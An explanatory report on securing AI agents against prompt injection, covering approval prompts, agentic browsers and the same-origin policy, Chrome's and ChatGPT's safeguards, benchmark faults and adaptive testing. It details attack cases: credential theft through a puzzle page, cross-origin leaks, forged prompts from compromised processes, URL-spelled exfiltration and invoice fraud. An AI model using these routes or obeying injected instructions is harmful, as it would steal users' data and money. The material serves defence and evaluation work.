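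People outside the software industry also did poorly. In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 of them supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who had to decide on every action approved these excessive actions 40.3% of the time.

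Another group in Yan's study first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, then approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Choosing "ask" mostly postponed the decision to a moment when people tended to say yes, though no attacker was involved and some of the actions were harmless.

Deception is even harder to spot when the agent itself presents the false information. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people realistic jobs to do with secretly compromised agents, and only 8.6% noticed.

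Some users avoid the prompts altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and in 80 of them the user had switched on automatic approval. In a small survey for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 people said they chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts. The paper proposes limiting each such grant to a stated scope. For the office assistant, "always allow" could cover payments to account A up to a set amount, instead of any payment.

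*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five commercial agents and found that these agents often make users choose between frequent prompts and an automatic reviewer that users can't inspect or control. An automatic reviewer may well do better than a tired person, but it is still a model making a judgement. In an earlier test, Anthropic's reviewer missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. The company in the example could use an automatic reviewer for minor actions and keep its fixed rule for payments.

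### What to ask and what to show

Asking less often should help, but even early in a session, five out of six testers approved the dangerous command. The mediator should therefore use rules and labels to decide whatever it can, and ask a person only when they have, or can get, information the software lacks. For example, it should ask staff about a supplier's bank account, which they can check by phone, rather than the twentieth routine file transfer of the day, which they can't usefully judge.

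The content of the approval request matters too. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) describe a user who tells an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. An injection leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. A request to approve sending `report.csv` to the auditor looks harmless, because the user wants to send the auditor a report.

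They tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, who made 12 decisions each:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
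| The same facts, arranged to explain the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing more evidence. The benefit of rearranging it is uncertain, because only 20 people used each version. Half of the proposed actions were unsafe, far more than reviewers would see at work, so they may be less alert there. Even with the best prompt, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe actions.

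For the payment to account B, a request built on this evidence could look like this:

```
ON HOLD: payment of 4,200 euros to account B
Your request:      "Pay today's supplier invoices"
Account on file:   A
Source of B:       an email from outside the company
If paid:           the money goes to an unverified account
                   and may be impossible to recover
What to do:        phone the supplier on the number in the register
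```

Software should fill in these lines from the tool call, the labels and the company's records, because an agent that has read the email might describe account B as confirmed. For the same reason, Anthropic removes the agent's explanations from its automatic reviewer's input. Kolluri and colleagues suggest showing labels and the origin of data, and *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) recommends showing whether an action can be undone. By contrast, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most products show a raw command on a single line. If any argument changes after a person approves the action, the mediator should request approval again.

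Approving a plan may work better for the trade fair list than ten separate approvals or one endorsement. The assistant could read the list, turn it into ten tool calls with their recipients and amounts, and ask the employee to approve them together. The mediator would then allow only those calls. An eleventh item hidden in the email would appear as an eleventh call, with the outside address beside it. If a later step depended on an earlier result, the assistant would have to ask again.

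Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans its coding agent presents, compared with 3% of individual permission prompts. This suggests that people look at plans more closely than at individual prompts, although many may reject a plan because they want the agent to do the work another way.

A company can test whether its reviewers are paying attention. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends measuring how long they take and how often they refuse, and occasionally giving them a proposal with a serious planted error, which software blocks from taking effect. If accounts staff approve a test payment with the wrong account number, the company should not count their approval as protection against real payments to the wrong account.

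## Limiting an agent that can click anything in a browser

The company can check who receives a payment because its payment tool has a separate field for the recipient's account. Many services offer no such tool, only a website meant for people, so an agent needs a browser to use them. The agent reads each page as text or as a screenshot, then clicks, types and opens addresses as a person would. An agentic browser is a browser with such an agent built in or added as an extension.

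If the office assistant paid invoices through the bank's website, the mediator would receive calls such as "type these characters into this box" and "click this button". The same click could confirm a payment on one page and dismiss a cookie notice on another. To identify the payee, the mediator would need a record of which box on the page holds the account number, and the bank can rearrange its page at any time. An agent that is allowed to click can do almost anything the user could do on the site, but without clicking it can only read.

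The browser is usually logged in to the user's accounts, so the agent can act in all of them. A single page may also combine the site's own text with strangers' comments and other companies' adverts. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an attack on the company's browser, which OpenAI found using a model it had trained to look for injections. An email in the user's inbox contained an instruction to send a resignation letter to the chief executive. When the user later asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, it read the email and sent the resignation letter.

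### The same-origin policy

Browsers have long had a rule that keeps websites apart. The same-origin policy, introduced in 1995, stops a script (a program that runs as part of a web page) from reading or changing a page that has a different origin. An origin combines three parts of a page's address: the scheme, such as http or https, the host name, and the port, a number that identifies a service on the server. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, write the origin of a page *w* as

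*o*(*w*) = (scheme(*w*), host(*w*), port(*w*))

A script on page *k* may read data from page *s* only if *o*(*k*) = *o*(*s*). All three parts have to match, as these examples show for a script on a page with the origin (http, www.example.com, 80):

| Scheme of the other page | Host | Port | Can the script read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| http | www.example.com | 80 | Yes |
| https | www.example.com | 443 | No |
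| http | example.com | 80 | No |
| http | www.example.com | 8080 | No |

The policy lets people open a hostile site in one tab and their bank in another. It also applies to frames, which are pages embedded in other pages, so an advert in a frame can't read the email displayed around it.

People can still copy text from one site and paste it into another, because the policy restricts only scripts. An agent can also move text between sites. What it reads on one site stays in its history, and it can type that text into the next site, which the browser treats as ordinary typing.

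The agent can break the separation between sites without any attacker. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a user asks the agent to summarise a page and enter the summary in a text box on that page. The page contains a frame from another site, so the agent passes the frame's contents to the site that owns the text box. An attacker can cause such a transfer by writing an instruction on a page that the agent visits after reading something private. Wang and colleagues tested five agentic browsers and found transfers of data between origins both with and without an attack.

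### Seven browsers tested in early 2026

In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) of the University of Washington examined how well seven products kept websites isolated from each other. They set up test pages on two domains, embedded some pages in others, and filled them with harmless facts about an invented person called Alice. In late January and early February, they manually prompted each agent to report what it could see and to carry out simple actions.

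| Browser | Reads frames from other origins | Reads tabs from other origins | Types into pages when the user asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, agent mode | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No |
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No |
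| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |

The first four products could both read a frame from another origin and type into a page, the two abilities an attacker needs to move data between sites. The researchers demonstrated data theft only on Atlas. In one version, a page stole text from a frame inside it. In the other, a frame stole text from the page around it, as a malicious advert on a webmail page might.

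For the other three, the researchers found the conditions for an attack but no working injection. In a basic test, they asked each agent to do what the page instructed. Atlas did so, while Claude, Comet and Gemini refused. The study shows that the separation between sites in these four products depended on the model's resistance to injection, which varies a great deal between models and tests. The researchers had not set out to develop sophisticated injections, so the study doesn't show how often an attack would succeed.

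Some agents had powers that would make a successful injection more harmful. Atlas in agent mode and Claude for Chrome could read a password that the page displayed as dots. Claude for Chrome could also run its own scripts inside any page, including frames from other origins.

Stored memory also carried information between sites. Near the end of the tests, Comet correctly listed animals that Alice had said she liked on several pages. Roesner and Kohlbrenner point out that a fake bank's phone number could enter an agent's memory in the same way, and the agent could later give it to the user as genuine. This requires no injection. If accounts staff asked such an agent for a supplier's number to check account B, they might phone the fraudster.

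According to the University of Washington, the researchers had good exchanges with Google, Microsoft and Brave. OpenAI and Perplexity declined the report, and Anthropic and Firefox did not respond. OpenAI said it declined because the report lacked an end-to-end injection attack. Roesner and Kohlbrenner recommend avoiding agentic browsers for now. The least risky one they tested, Firefox AI Mode, was also the least capable. It sent the model the text of a page only when the user pressed a button to summarise it.

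### A game that led to stolen credentials

LayerX, which sells browser security, used an attack it called BioShocking to get data out of all six agentic browsers and extensions it tested. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a web page with a puzzle that rewarded wrong answers. Once an agent had accepted that the usual rules didn't apply, the game told it to open another page and copy some text. That page redirected the agent to the user's work account on GitHub, where it copied login credentials and sent them to the attacker. None of the agents objected. The credentials were a harmless test file, and the demonstration doesn't show how often the attack would work.

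The six tools were Atlas, Comet, Claude's Chrome extension, Fellou, Genspark and Sigma. Android Authority reported that LayerX told their makers about the attack between October 2025 and January 2026. OpenAI fixed the problem in Atlas. Anthropic tried to fix it, but LayerX said the patch failed. Perplexity closed the report without making a change, and the other three companies didn't reply.

A mediator could ignore the game and check the agent's actions. The agent read text from a logged-in account and sent it to an unrelated site. LayerX recommends requiring the user's confirmation before an agent reads from a logged-in account.

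### Rules that follow origins

Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) proposes extending the same-origin policy to agents. The browser would keep a list of every origin whose content had entered the conversation and apply a fixed rule:

- If the list is empty, the agent may contact any site.
- If it contains one origin, the agent may contact only that origin.
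- If it contains more than one, the agent may contact no site at all, because nobody can tell which origin influenced the model.

Ordinary code can apply this rule without judging any text. The rule would have stopped the BioShocking theft, since the agent had read both the game and GitHub before it sent the credentials. But an agent that had compared prices at two shops could no longer buy from either. Search results contain text from many sites, so Trail of Bits would allow a search only while the list is empty. The office assistant could read an invoice in a webmail account but could not then open the bank's website to pay it.

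Wang and colleagues propose a less restrictive check called SOPGuard. It labels data with its origin and carries the labels over to whatever the model writes, much as FIDES does. If the agent is about to enter data on a site with a different origin, SOPGuard stops it and prompts the user for approval. In the team's tests, it eliminated unauthorised data transfers and increased running time by about 2–6%. With the invoice assistant, however, the prompt would appear for every account number copied from webmail to the bank. It would be the same for account B as for a genuine account, and staff who saw it with every invoice might approve out of habit.

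Neither rule separates content written by different people on the same site. Trail of Bits sent an Instagram user a direct message containing an injection. When the user asked for a summary of the page or the latest message, the agent collected names of contacts or parts of other messages. It could then send them out through Instagram's chat, without leaving the site. Webmail has the same weakness, because a stranger's email and the company's private correspondence share an origin.

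### Chrome's lists, its critic and its confirmations

Google combines fixed checks with models' judgements. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes two sets of origins for each task. The agent can only read content from read-only origins, but can also click and type on read-writable ones. If a recipe site were read-only and a supermarket read-writable, the agent could read the ingredients and add them to the supermarket basket, but could not enter anything on the recipe site.

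Chrome's own code enforces the sets. If a frame comes from an unlisted origin, Chrome can keep it from the agent's model. Before Chrome adds a new origin, a separate model checks whether it is relevant to the task. That model doesn't see page content, so injected text can't reach it directly. The same check applies when a page redirects the agent to a new site. If a user had asked only for help with LayerX's puzzle, this check should have stopped Chrome from adding GitHub. This is a prediction, because LayerX didn't test Chrome's agent.

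Google's first version tracked only the read-writable set. A few weeks after Google published the design, Gemini still read frames from other origins in the Washington tests when asked about a page. Roesner and Kohlbrenner also found it unclear how well the choice of relevant origins would withstand malicious input.

After the planner proposes an action, another Gemini-based model, the User Alignment Critic, checks whether the action serves the user's request. It receives metadata about the action but no unfiltered web content. If it rejects the action, the planner has to try something else or return control to the user. If the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the critic could stop the agent from sending a resignation letter. It is less useful against the invoice fraud, because the employee did ask for a payment at the bank and the critic has no supplier register to check the payee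 against. The planner also writes the proposal that the critic examines, so an attacker who misleads the planner may still influence the critic indirectly.

Chrome also asks the user to confirm certain steps. Different parts of the system decide when to ask, and each leaves something uncovered:

| Safeguard | What makes the decision | What could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Origin sets | A model chooses the origins, and code enforces the choice | A harmful transfer between two permitted sites, or an attack within one |
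| Alignment critic | A model | A harmful action that fits the request |
| Limit on addresses the model writes | Code, which allows only known public addresses | Information conveyed by which public address the agent opens |
| Confirmation before opening a sensitive site, such as a bank | Code, using a fixed list | A sensitive site missing from the list |
| Confirmation before signing in with Google's password manager | Chrome, which keeps stored passwords from the model | Actions on sites where the user is already logged in |
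| Confirmation before a payment, purchase or message | Partly a model, which has to recognise the step | A step it fails to recognise, or one the user wrongly approves |

The last safeguard is weaker than a payment tool that always runs its check. Parker writes that the agent "will try to pause" before such actions and that Google is still improving its accuracy. A separate classifier also checks each page for injections, but Parker acknowledges it can't catch everything.

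In August, *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) described the same main layers and added some controls for companies. An agent can't open or export data that the employee isn't allowed to access, and Chrome's history marks the background pages that an agent visited. Even with these controls, if an employee is allowed to pay invoices, their agent could still pay account B.

### How ChatGPT checks an address

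In the ForcedLeak attack, an agent could disclose customer data just by loading an image whose address contained it. OpenAI's Safe Url is meant to stop leaks of this kind in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains the check:

1. A crawler, which is a program that explores the public web, records the addresses it finds. It has no access to anyone's conversations or accounts.
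2. When ChatGPT is about to fetch an address automatically, software looks for that exact address in the crawler's index.
3. If the address is there, ChatGPT may load it. The address existed independently of the conversation, so it is unlikely to contain the user's private data.
4. If it isn't there, the software either tells the agent to try another site or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation.

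The lookup is deterministic and doesn't depend on whether the agent is following an injected instruction. OpenAI decided against relying on a list of trusted sites because many such sites can redirect a visitor elsewhere. Checking whole addresses avoids trusting everything on a site, but it flags some legitimate links. For example, a supplier might email a download link created for one invoice, which no public crawler would have seen. The user then has to decide whether to open it.

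Safe Url can also miss a leak that uses only public addresses. An attacker can assign a letter to each of several indexed pages and have the agent spell out a secret by opening the matching pages in order, according to a daily.dev summary of a post on the security blog Embrace The Red. The post suggests storing copies of pages and preventing repeated visits to the same address in a session. These measures would make the attack slower or harder, but an attacker could prepare more pages.

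Checking addresses also can't detect what an agent reveals through its choices. *AgentTell* (2026) tested six models in 9,760 sessions to see whether an agent's choices during an ordinary task could reveal to one site what it had learned on another. Such leaks occurred without hostile text, a request for the secret, or a violation of the same-origin policy.

OpenAI promises only that Safe Url will prevent an agent from quietly leaking data through a URL, not that the page is truthful or its instructions are safe. An agent could still enter private data in a form on a permitted page. OpenAI designed the Atlas agent to ask for confirmation before making purchases or sending emails, but this again relied on the agent recognising the action.

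Atlas's logged-out mode was a more dependable protection, because an injection can't make an agent use an account it isn't logged in to. But the agent also can't read the user's email or pay from their bank account, so the mode suits research better than paying invoices. OpenAI advised users to choose logged-out mode whenever a task didn't need an account, and otherwise to log in only to the sites the task required.

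*OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (Stan, 2026) reported that Atlas would close on 9 August and that its agentic browsing would move to a new ChatGPT desktop app. *OpenAI Shutters Its Browser Amidst Major Changes* (MediaPost, 2026) adds that some features would move to a Chrome extension. The Washington and LayerX results for Atlas therefore concern a discontinued product. A company moving to the app or the extension should test which safeguards carried over, especially whether the agent can still work logged out.

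Other products may offer less protection. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found that Comet had no approval steps once a user had started a task. Its maker, Perplexity, had published work on resisting injection but had not documented any sandbox or other containment.

### When an attacker goes around the agent

These checks assume that the browser can tell the user's requests from a website's messages. In *Site Isolation is Dead*, Lee, Keum and colleagues found that this assumption failed in all nine products they examined (two open-source agentic browsers and seven extensions). Modern browsers run each website in a separate process, so a site that takes over its own process can't easily reach the others. The nine products handled the user's prompts in another, protected process. But that process didn't verify where a prompt had come from, so a hostile page that had taken over its own process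 could send a forged prompt, which the agent then carried out as the user's request.

The attacker first needs a flaw that lets a page run arbitrary code in its process. Lee and colleagues found that at least one such flaw in Chrome became public every two months, on average, between 2023 and 2025. Updates fix known flaws, but Trail of Bits notes that many agentic browsers are weeks or months behind on Chromium's security patches. A critic that compares actions with the user's request offers little protection here, because the attacker has forged the request. Lee and colleagues recommend verifying the origin of every prompt and restricting which processes can read the agent's stored data.

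Browser extensions create another risk. *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, September 2026) reported that a malicious extension could manipulate the agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon, as well as Claude in Chrome. A company can reduce this risk by running its agent in a browser with no other extensions.

### Keeping the bank out of the browser

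The invoice assistant may still need a browser to download invoices from suppliers' websites. Trail of Bits recommends giving the agent's tools a separate browser, without the user's logins, and using separate tools for particular services. The company could also use a fresh browser for each supplier, like the scanning agent's disposable machine. Each browser would be logged in to that supplier's site and unable to reach any other. An injection on the site could falsify the invoice, but the browser would have no access to the company's mail or bank.

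The assistant would then pay through its usual payment tool, so the mediator's checks would apply. If the bank offered only a website, the company could ask it to limit the assistant's login to payees that accounts staff had already registered, and to require a staff member's login to add another. The bank's software receives the account number when the agent submits the form, so it could refuse account B without interpreting the agent's clicks.

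## Testing whether the defence holds

A mistake in any of the invoice assistant's protections could still send 4,200 euros to account B, so the company should attack the finished assistant before relying on it. It should also measure how much ordinary work the assistant completes, because an assistant that refused all payments would prevent fraud but be useless for paying invoices.

### How AgentDojo measures an agent

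Many of the results so far come from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which has four simulated environments: an office with email, calendar and files; a Slack workspace; a travel agency; and a bank. It includes 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill saved in a file, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. Pairing every task with every goal in the same environment gives 629 security cases. In each case, software puts the injected text somewhere an outsider could plausibly have written it. The agent then works on the user's task with tools that change the simulated data.

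The benchmark reports three measures:

- *Utility without attack* is the share of user tasks the agent completes when nobody has injected anything.
- *Utility under attack* is the share of security cases in which the agent still completes the user's task correctly, with no harmful side effects.
- *Attack success rate* is the share of security cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

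Measuring utility under attack identifies agents that ignore the attacker's command but also abandon the user's task. In the original tests, most models' task completion rates were 10 to 25 percentage points lower under attack.

Ordinary code scores each run by inspecting the simulated data afterwards, for example to check whether money reached the attacker's account. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the scorer because an injection that fooled the agent might fool the scorer too. The choice of scorer also affects the measured success rate. In the shell-based tests by Nguyen and colleagues, average attack success was 19.6% when a model scored each run from its record and 15.4% when automatic checks did.

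Small changes in an attack's wording also affect how often it succeeds, so a test that uses poorly worded attacks will make a defence look stronger than it is. AgentDojo's standard attack is a message telling the agent to do something else before the user's task. Against GPT-4o, it succeeded 45.8% of the time when it used no names and 23.7% when it addressed the model as Claude. Choosing the best of four wordings for each case raised the success rate by about ten percentage points.

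The benchmark has changed since 2024, so results from different versions are not directly comparable. *SecOPD* (2026) counts 949 security cases in a later version, 560 of them in the office environment, which originally had 240. Some of the new attacker goals, which involve stealing data in bulk, came from *agentdojo inspect*, a version listed in the US government's data catalogue.

AgentDojo also has faults. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) shows a task in which the injected text overwrote the bill that the user had asked the agent to pay, so no agent could complete the task under attack, however good its defence was.

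### Four faults that produce believable numbers

Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, audited another injection benchmark and found four faults. None caused an error message, and each led to a plausible but wrong result.

A test can count attacks that never reached the agent. In one test, the software inserted the attacker's text only if a description field exactly matched one of four phrases. The field did not match in 39 of 43 attacks, so the agent never received the text, but the software still counted those runs as attacks. A tester can have software confirm before each run that the text is in place and that the user's task requires the agent to read it. For the invoice assistant, the log should list the attacker's email among the messages the assistant processed.

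The tester should also check that the agent can do what the attacker wants. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), AgentDojo does this by giving the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary user request. If the agent fails even then, its failure under attack is not evidence that the defence works.

The software counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used a tool the attacker wanted it to use, even if the user's task needed the same tool. When Shaw rescored 258 recorded runs by looking at the arguments passed to the tools, the attack success rate fell from 21.7% to 1.2%. The company should therefore define success as a payment to account B, and confirm that a legitimate payment to account A does not count.

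All the scenarios shared one small set of emails and files, so some harmless tasks required a file that did not exist. When these tasks failed, the software counted the failures as over-blocking by the defence. It even reported a high rate of wrongful refusals for an agent that had no defence. A tester should first run every harmless task without the defence, then count a failure as over-blocking only when the defence blocks a call that the task needed.

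An agent can also look secure because it is too weak to carry out an attacker's instructions. One small model in Shaw's study could not produce a valid tool call for any of ten trivial tasks, so attacks on it would fail with or without a defence.

The benchmark saved only final percentages, so nobody could have discovered the other faults from its results. A tester should save every tool call with its arguments and result, any rule that blocked it, the agent's final answer, and the versions of the model, policy and test. With these records, the tester can correct a scoring mistake without running the agent again.

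In the original benchmark, attacks on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, succeeded 62.8% of the time. In the corrected tests, the model read the injected text in 41 of 43 attacks but never followed it. Shaw warns that this does not show that the model is safe, because nobody had adapted the attacks to it.

Shaw then ran the corrected tests on GPT-5.6 Terra, with and without a second model that judged each proposed call against the user's request. One of the 43 attacks succeeded in each condition, so the judge added no measurable security. With the judge, wrongful refusals rose from four of the 52 harmless tasks (7.7%) to six (11.5%). The four counted without the judge must be tasks that the agent failed by itself, since it had no defence in that condition.

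This is weak evidence against judging models in general, because there was only one successful attack to prevent. *PolicyGuard* (2026) tested a similar checker on airline tasks, using tool results that contained a false note of prior approval. Forbidden changes went through in 11 of 96 trials without the checker and in 2 of 96 with it.

### Testing the mediator without relying on the model

Because a mediator is ordinary code, a tester can send it tool calls directly instead of waiting for a model to propose them. Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, wrote 33 harmful variants of tool calls. Some added an extra recipient to an email, for example, while others used a web address that only resembled a permitted one. They tried the variants on four policies:

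| Policy | Harmful variants allowed, out of 33 |
|---|---|
| List of permitted tools | 27 |
| Simple checks on arguments | 18 |
| More careful checks on arguments | 6 |
| Permissions tied to the user's task, with limits on where confidential data can go | 1 |

When the researchers tested complete agents with attacks that did not vary the arguments in this way, the simple checks performed about as well as the careful ones. A test of the whole agent can therefore miss flaws in a simple check that direct calls would expose. For the invoice policy, a tester could send an account number with extra spaces, a negative amount, or two simultaneous payments that together exceed the daily limit.

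Testers still need to test the whole agent, but they should record separately what the model proposed and what the mediator allowed. With the strictest of the four policies in place, two small open-weight models proposed the attacker's call in 64% and 84% of runs, but the attacker achieved their goal in only 1.3% and 7.7%. Without both figures, a tester can't tell whether the mediator stopped the attacks or the model ignored them. *AutoDojo*, for example, reports that standard attacks succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no added defence, so almost any defence would appear to work on that model.

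A stricter method is to assume that the attacker already controls the model. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, used it to test a Google system that writes a policy for each request and can specify the order of tool calls. For each user task and attacker goal, they asked whether the policy allowed any route to the goal:

1. If the goal requires a tool that the policy forbids, the attack fails.
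2. If software can replay a known attack without the policy blocking it, the attack succeeds.
3. If neither check settles the matter, a model plays the attacker and searches for a permitted route.
4. People decide any cases that remain.

Sapien's policies ruled out 93–95% of the 949 AgentDojo attacks, depending on which model wrote the policies, compared with 83–87% for lists of permitted tools. For Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks, the team also wrote 212 attacks designed to use tools that the user's task needed. Sapien ruled out 65% of these, compared with 32% for the lists.

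These results count every route left open, even if no injection could get a real model to take it, so they look worse than the near-zero attack rates of some other defences. Most of the remaining attacks depended on the meaning of what the agent read or wrote, such as a false statement in a file it was allowed to create.

### What an adaptive attacker would try

Adaptive attacks defeated most filters by making malicious text look harmless, but an attacker facing a mediator also has to get a harmful action past its rules. Narisetty and colleagues propose testing mediators against an attacker who knows the policy and revises the attack after each attempt. The tests should cover the rules, the labels, the person who approves actions, and the actions the policy already allows.

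If a model writes or updates the rules, injected text may cause it to add a permission. If people write the rules, the tester can try to alter the information the rules depend on. For the invoice assistant, the tester would try to make it edit the supplier register or the record of the day's payments.

A tester can attack the labels by looking for places where the software mistakes a stranger's text for trusted data, such as a document an employee has saved. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes an attacker who passes data through several tool calls to hide its origin. The company could test for this by having the assistant copy account B into a spreadsheet and read it back, then checking that the number is still labelled as untrusted. The same attacker can exploit refusals, because the agent sees when the mediator blocks a call. A refusal can reveal, for instance, that a supplier is not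 on the register.

Testing the approver requires real staff. The company could send them a notice about account B that includes a phone number "for confirmation", and see whether they call that number or the one on the register. It should also test repeated requests. In every run of a simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues, a hijacked agent with no rules to restrain it kept asking for approval until a dangerous action went through. Limiting the agent to one request per task reduced this to 17.3% of runs. The simulation used an assumed error rate for reviewers, so it shows how persistence can work but not how often real staff would give in.

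An attacker may not need to break any rule. Debenedetti and colleagues found that in 17% of AgentDojo's original cases, the tools needed for the user's task were also sufficient for the attack. The company could test for this by giving the invoice assistant a registered supplier's 4,900-euro invoice for goods that never arrived. The mediator should allow the payment, because the policy does not check whether the company owes the money. The tester should record the payment as a successful attack, even though the mediator worked as designed.

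### Two retests of Progent

In their June 2026 retest of Progent, Narisetty and colleagues followed part of this method. They used the small model Qwen2.5-7B both as the agent and to write Progent's rules. They took eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo environments, paired them with every attacker goal, and ran every pair three times. Their adaptive attack presented the malicious action as a harmless, already authorised step, to try to get the model to add a rule allowing it.

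| Environment | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, Progent | Attack success, Progent and adaptive attack | Utility under attack, no defence | Utility under attack, Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Office | 0% | 0% | 0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

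The adaptive attack did no better on average than the standard one. The agent with Progent completed fewer tasks. It also needed about fifteen times as many model calls per task, because a model wrote the rules and reviewed them after each tool call.

No attack succeeded in the office environment, even without Progent. In the run that the team examined, the model read the injected command in a calendar entry and just answered the user's question. The office results therefore don't measure Progent's effect, but they lower every average. In banking and Slack alone, average attack success was about 39% without Progent, 6% with it, and 4% under the adaptive attack.

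The adaptive attack may also have been weaker than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that its gentler wording made the agent less likely to obey. They tried only one handwritten template, and did not search automatically for better wording or design an attack to stay within the actions Progent allowed. The small model may have written worse rules than GPT-4o, which Progent's developers had used. The team works for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on the same approach. They conclude only that the results are consistent with mediators being harder to defeat than filters.

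*AutoDojo* describes a broader retest of ten defences on five models, with 389 AgentDojo cases from every environment except the office. The attacks came from an automated search similar to the one Nasr and colleagues had used against filters. The attacking model had six rounds for each attacker goal. It received only the success rate of each text and was not told which defence it faced.

One of the attacks it produced closely resembles the invoice fraud. PIGuard, a filter that had stopped every standard attack, let through a bill that contained no command to the agent. The bill stated that the payment destination had changed, and the agent paid the attacker.

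The rule-based defences resisted the new attacks much better. Across the five models, the attacks succeeded 0.5–7.7% of the time against Progent and 0–1.8% against CaMeL. Without any attack, Progent reduced the share of tasks completed by 4 to 11 percentage points, and CaMeL by 25 to 51. The attacker in these tests never saw the policy, so it knew less than the one Narisetty and colleagues propose. The researchers also updated Progent's rules with a cheaper model during the search than in the final test, so an attacker who practised against the final configuration might succeed more often.

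### What zero successful attacks can show

Even if Anthropic's 129 browser scenarios had been a random sample, its perfect score would have left room for a failure rate of up to 2.3%. Such upper limits follow from the formula for repeated attempts, in which *n* independent attacks, each with success probability *p*, all fail with probability

(1 − *p*)^*n*

The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%. If the true rate were any higher, a test with no successes would happen less than 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives

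*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small. If 300 attacks fail, for example, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1%.

The table applies this rule to three results in which no attack succeeded:

| Defence | Attacks | 95% upper limit (3/*n*) | Why the true rate could be higher |
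|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw's restriction on available tools, with GPT-5.6 Terra | 43 | 7.0% | The attacks did not adapt to the defence |
| Aljumaily and colleagues' strictest policy combined with text marking and a filter | 156 for each model | 1.9% | The attacks covered only 13 tasks |
| The check on outgoing replies by Deep and colleagues | 15,000 | 0.02% | Many attacks were revisions of earlier ones, and encoded leaks did not count |

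Shaw gives a slightly higher limit of 8.2% for the 43 attacks, using a different method of calculation.

The rule assumes that the attacks are independent, but repeated runs of the same task usually are not. When Aljumaily and colleagues tested their strictest policy without the filter, all the successful attacks on the larger model came from one task, in which the attacker got the agent to put a false pressure status in a report it was allowed to write. The 7.7% success rate would result if attacks always worked on that task and never on the other 12. If tasks generally behave this way, 156 failed attacks on 13 tasks provide about as much evidence as 13 independent attacks, and the upper limit is about 21% instead of 1.9%.

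Adaptive tests are often small because each attempt requires a complete run of the agent. The public code for *SecPO* (2026), a method of training models to resist injection, runs its adaptive attack on only 80 pairs of AgentDojo tasks and goals. Even if every attack failed, the upper limit on the success rate would be almost 4%. That limit would also apply only to attacks similar to those in the test, and a real attacker can try others.

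To support a claim that fewer than one attack in a thousand succeeds, the company would need to run about 3,000 independent attacks and have none succeed. Running 30 attacks a hundred times each would not be enough, because a fixed rule returns the same result whenever it receives the same call and the same records. For a short rule, such as one that compares accounts with the supplier register, the company can learn more by reading the code and trying every kind of mismatch. It can save repeated runs for the parts that vary, the model and the people who approve its actions.

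## Deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable

Even if tests find no way around the invoice assistant's mediator, an attacker can still do harm without breaking the mediator's rules. The company has to work out what such an attacker could do, how much that would cost the company, and whether the assistant is still worth using.

### Fraud that follows the rules

A fraudster who breaks into a registered supplier's mailbox could send an invoice for 4,900 euros when the company owes 3,100. The invoice names account A and is under the limit, so the mediator allows the payment. The extra 1,800 euros go to the supplier, who can return them or, if dishonest, keep them. To profit, the fraudster has to control account A too, or trick the supplier into "refunding" the difference to another account.

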